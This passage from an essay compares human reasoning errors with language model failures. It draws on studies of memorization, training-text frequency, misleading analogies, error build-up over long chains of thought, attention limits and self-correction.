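The link to frequency is easier to check when the training text is public, as it is for OLMo 2. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted how often each of the model's 20 most probable tokens at each point followed the preceding words in the training text. In one answer, the model wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times" in a list that contains it six times. "Appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training text, and the model's probabilities correlated closely with the phrase counts (rank correlation 0.81).

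Common continuations of this kind were the leading source of up to 67% of wrong tokens. The method compares three kinds of association with earlier text and counts the strongest as the source, even if all three are weak, so these continuations did not necessarily cause 67% of the errors.

Accuracy also fell on rare versions of the problems, from 82.0% to 25.6% on school maths. But the researchers made the problems rarer by using longer numbers, decimals or base 2, which would make them harder for people too. On bare calculations, accuracy fell by 50 percentage points with a chain of thought and 22 without one. Li and colleagues interpret the larger drop as a sign that a chain of thought increases reliance on memorised patterns. However, the model kept a larger share of its original accuracy with a chain of thought (44%) than without one (34%).

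### Recall and reasoning inside a model

Logan's theory separates stored answers from a general method, and some experiments look for a similar division inside models. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found patterns in a model's internal activity that distinguish reasoning from recall. Altering these patterns changed how well the model did on reasoning tasks. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), which used only 60 questions, reports that disabling the parts linked to recall lowered factual accuracy but left reasoning intact, and that disabling the parts linked to reasoning did the reverse.

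*Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small models on problems such as four-digit additions, some with deliberately wrong answers. The models memorised the wrong answers but still used their general method when producing them. Their memories depended on that method, whereas a memory in Logan's race can win without it. Larger models may work differently.

Models can also do worse on unfamiliar material without being misled by a familiar answer. *MemoReason* (2026) gave models documents about real facts and matching documents about invented ones. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the invented versions, but the wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones. A lower score on unfamiliar material therefore does not show an Einstellung effect unless the familiar answer also appears among the errors. It did in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), where models often answered altered versions of 25 famous logic puzzles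 with remembered solutions to the originals. People did better than the models on the altered puzzles.

### Priors from experience and priors from text

Doctors form their expectations partly by seeing patients and learning how their cases turned out. A model forms its expectations mainly from what people have written, which is a biased sample of what happens, so those expectations can match the text and still be wrong about the world. Medical journals, for example, publish rare cases because they are rare. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) cites evidence that models favour uncommon actions over common ones, perhaps because people seldom write about the common ones.

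A strong prior can also keep a model from using what it knows. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In another test, models read a description that could fit either of two scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out. They often chose the wrong scientist even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

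The researchers explain this with a mathematical model in which the more frequent association determines the answer. But they assume that the prompt does not change the relative probability of the two candidates, so only frequency can affect the result. Their mathematical model therefore describes what happens when a language model ignores evidence, but does not explain why it ignores it.

A model can also learn a human error directly from people's mistakes in its training text, without any human limit on memory or attention. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on maths with a controlled share of errors. When 60% of the examples followed the same false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, they preferred it in 90%.

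The models preferred the right answer in 74.5% of comparisons when the errors were random, but in only 47.2% when the errors followed a consistent rule, even though both kinds corrupted the same number of steps. Random errors may have less influence because they are spread over many different wrong answers. If so, models should copy mistakes that many people make in the same way more readily than individual slips. Psychologists also tend to study these common mistakes, so a close match between model errors and human fallacies is weak evidence of a shared cause.

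Several kinds of evidence could help to tell copying from a shared cause.

| Test | If the model copied the error | If people and the model share the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model without text that contains the error | The error should disappear | The error should still appear |
| Vary how often the error appears in training | The error should follow its frequency | The error should change less |
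| Use a new task with no published answers | The error should be rare | The error should still appear |
| Remove the condition that misleads people | The error may remain | The error should disappear |

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared models on 32 biases while varying their pre-training, instruction data and random seed, and traced the biases mainly to pre-training. Knowing that a bias arises in pre-training does not establish whether people and models share its cause, because a model could copy human errors at that stage or develop them independently.

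Copying known solutions can also hide a model's weakness. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found that eight models averaged 96% on standard probability problems and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Performance fell by over 20% when the researchers disguised well-known wordings. The internet is full of correct solutions to famous paradoxes, so a model can repeat one without being able to solve the same problem in another form.

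### Word analogies that mislead people and models

Russin, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which models could not have copied people (*Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, 2025). People and language models both recognize the analogy "nose is to smell as tongue is to taste" more easily than "nose is to smell as antenna is to signal". The words in the second analogy come from different subjects and rarely appear together.

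The researchers trained small models from scratch on invented symbols. Each symbol belonged to one of two groups and had a hidden position on a five-by-five grid. An analogy was correct if both pairs of symbols were the same distance and direction apart. When analogies between the groups made up less than one in a thousand training examples, the models did poorly on them, although they had learned the grid well enough to solve new analogies within a group. Writing out the relation between the first two symbols before answering largely removed the problem. This shows that rarity can produce the effect in models trained without human text, but it doesn't establish that rarity causes the effect in people.

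The same study tested people and Llama models on a new puzzle that combines two analogies. In one example, the first panel contains "library" and "story", the second "building" and "book", and the third "stable" and "layer". The solver has to choose the two words for the last panel. The answer is "horse" and "cake", because a library holds books as a stable holds horses, and a story is a level of a building as a layer is a level of a cake. A library is also a building and a story can fill a book, but those pairings don't lead to an available answer.

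The researchers measured the pull of the wrong pairings by how similar the words are in meaning:

interference = similarity of the wrong pairs − similarity of the right pairs

In two experiments, with 26 and 54 participants, people were slower and less accurate when interference was high. The Llama models that could solve single analogies well were also less accurate on these puzzles. The puzzle was new, so the models had no published wrong answers to copy. They had learned from human writing that libraries are buildings, which is true and misleading only in this puzzle. Similarity in meaning is therefore one of the better candidates for a shared cause.

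Working step by step didn't clearly help people or models. Some participants could colour the words to show one possible pairing at a time, or view one analogy at a time. They took longer than the others but were no more accurate. Those who spent more time on the correct pairing did better, though they may have stayed on it because they had already spotted the answer. In preliminary tests, models did worse when told to write out each possible reading first.

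### How errors build up in a chain of thought

A long chain of thought gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step is 99% reliable, errors are independent and one error ruins the answer, all 100 steps of a chain succeed about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). But splitting a problem into more steps also makes each step easier, so the shortest chain is not necessarily the best.

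Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, combine the two effects. In their simplest version, the chance of a correct answer after *N* steps is proportional to

[(1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*/*N*)]<sup>*N*</sup>

Here *s* is the chance of setting up a step wrongly, and *d* is the difficulty of the whole problem relative to the model's ability. The table uses invented values, with *s* at 1% and *d* at 0.9 for a weaker model and 0.3 for a stronger one.

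| Steps | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 69% |
| 2 | 30% | 71% |
| 7 | 36% | 69% |
| 50 | 24% | 45% |
| 100 | 15% | 27% |

Both models' accuracy rises and then falls as the number of steps increases, but the stronger model peaks at two steps and the weaker one at seven. In tests on hard competition maths, the best length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and four for one with 72 billion. The researchers compared 60 solutions of different lengths to each question, so confusion may again account for some of the long, wrong solutions.

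The researchers had more control in an experiment on small models that added lists of numbers. For problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% when the solution took five steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. These results support the idea of a best length, but they don't fit the simplest formula, which predicts that easier steps should be more reliable. If errors were independent, each step was about 99.2% reliable in the five-step solutions but 98.4% in the 24-step ones, where each step contained only one addition.

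*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also objects that Wu and colleagues rely on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty. Its own theory still gives the lowest error at an intermediate depth, so the rise and fall in accuracy does not depend on those assumptions alone.

### Limits of attention

A rival explanation is that later steps are less reliable because the model must process more text. When a model writes a token, its attention mechanism assigns earlier tokens weights that add up to one. As the text grows, the weight can spread over more tokens, leaving less for the relevant one.

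Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on puzzles that require exact tracking, such as following a set of objects through repeated rearrangements. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed 30. Their fitted values imply an error rate of about 3% at the tenth step and 5% at the thirtieth. At a constant error rate of 2% per step, the model would have solved about 55% of the 30-move puzzles.

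Guo and colleagues assume in their calculations that attention stays usable for about 150 steps, far fewer than would fit in a context of some 100,000 tokens. Their data determine only the ratio between this figure and another value. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in error they need to explain. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention to key tokens, which they did not measure separately.

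The puzzles that needed more moves were also harder, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model fail puzzles it would otherwise solve. Training on solutions of the best length improved accuracy by only 0.9 points, which suggests that a poor choice of length was not the main problem. Letting models use outside programs helped much more, raising accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%.

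The two explanations can both be true. They differ over whether shorter steps or less reliance on earlier text would help more.

### What self-correction changes

Both calculations assume that one mistake makes the whole task fail, but a model can notice and repair errors. If it repairs 90% of them, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. If checking also introduces errors into one in 200 correct steps, the success rate falls to about 55%.

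*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) surveys conflicting evidence on how much models gain from reviewing their work. Some researchers find that this reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing, while others find it superficial. One study suggests that reflection mostly confirms a model's first answer, but that training on text containing reflection makes first answers more accurate. If so, reflection may help a model more during training than when it answers a question.

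The survey also describes evidence that overthinking often begins when a model's quick first answer conflicts with its later reasoning. But the conflict doesn't mean the first answer was better, as the chess Grandmasters showed.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Language models have no practised movements to disrupt, but their nearest equivalent may be an answer they can recall whole. OLMo 2 capitalised 87.5% of book titles correctly when it answered directly and 26.7% when it used a chain of thought. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra steps gave it more chances to go wrong. This looks a little like a golfer attending to each part of a stroke, but the golfer also has to control a moving body in real time.

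There is no evidence that arousal affects models as it affects people. Mentioning a deadline or a large reward in a prompt may change the answer, but that doesn't show that anything like human anxiety is involved.

Models also don't share people's small working memory, although having a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

A researcher can also run a model again with no memory of its first attempt. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that picking the shortest of several answers raised accuracy on maths by 2.2 to 15.7 points over picking one at random. This can work even if length itself does no harm. Taking a majority vote across attempts helps with random slips but makes a consistent fixation worse. If each of five independent attempts is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time.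 But if a trap lowers each attempt's accuracy to 40% and the wrong attempts agree, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Developers can also retrain a model. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with 24 additions, reinforcement learning moved the small model towards the five-step solutions that worked best. Doctors can learn to avoid a trap as well, but each must learn separately, while one round of training changes every copy of a model. A weakness in one version may therefore be gone from the next. Until then, every copy has it, whereas ten doctors may not all share a weakness because their experience differs at least partly.

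Larger size and longer reasoning cause different failures, as the tests of reasoning length showed. They can also interact, since according to Wu and colleagues, the best chain of thought is shorter for a stronger model.

### How useful the human findings are

Human findings are most useful for identifying conditions that cause errors. Psychologists have found that a familiar answer hides a better one, that similar meanings interfere with each other, and that words can distort a judgement. Researchers can switch a version of each condition on and off in a model. Psychologists' methods also carry over to models, which is the main argument of *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. For example, an experiment that removes a familiar answer is informative for both people and models.

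One objection is that researchers may not need the human findings at all. *Embers of Autoregression* correctly predicted a weakness from what models are trained to do, without starting from any human failure. Few people would walk to a car wash to have their car washed, so studies of human error would hardly have suggested testing models on that. Where models do make human mistakes, they may have copied them from their training text. On this view, the training text would predict the errors better than psychology would, and the likeness would be mostly superficial.

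A fair test would compare the two approaches on new tasks. One group of researchers would predict a model's errors from human results, and another from the frequency of phrases and solutions in its training text, both before seeing the model's answers. Nobody seems to have done this. Frequency would probably predict errors better on familiar phrases and famous puzzles, where researchers can count how often they appear in the training text. Human results might help more on tasks like the word analogies, where the wrong answer comes from a misleading combination of facts.
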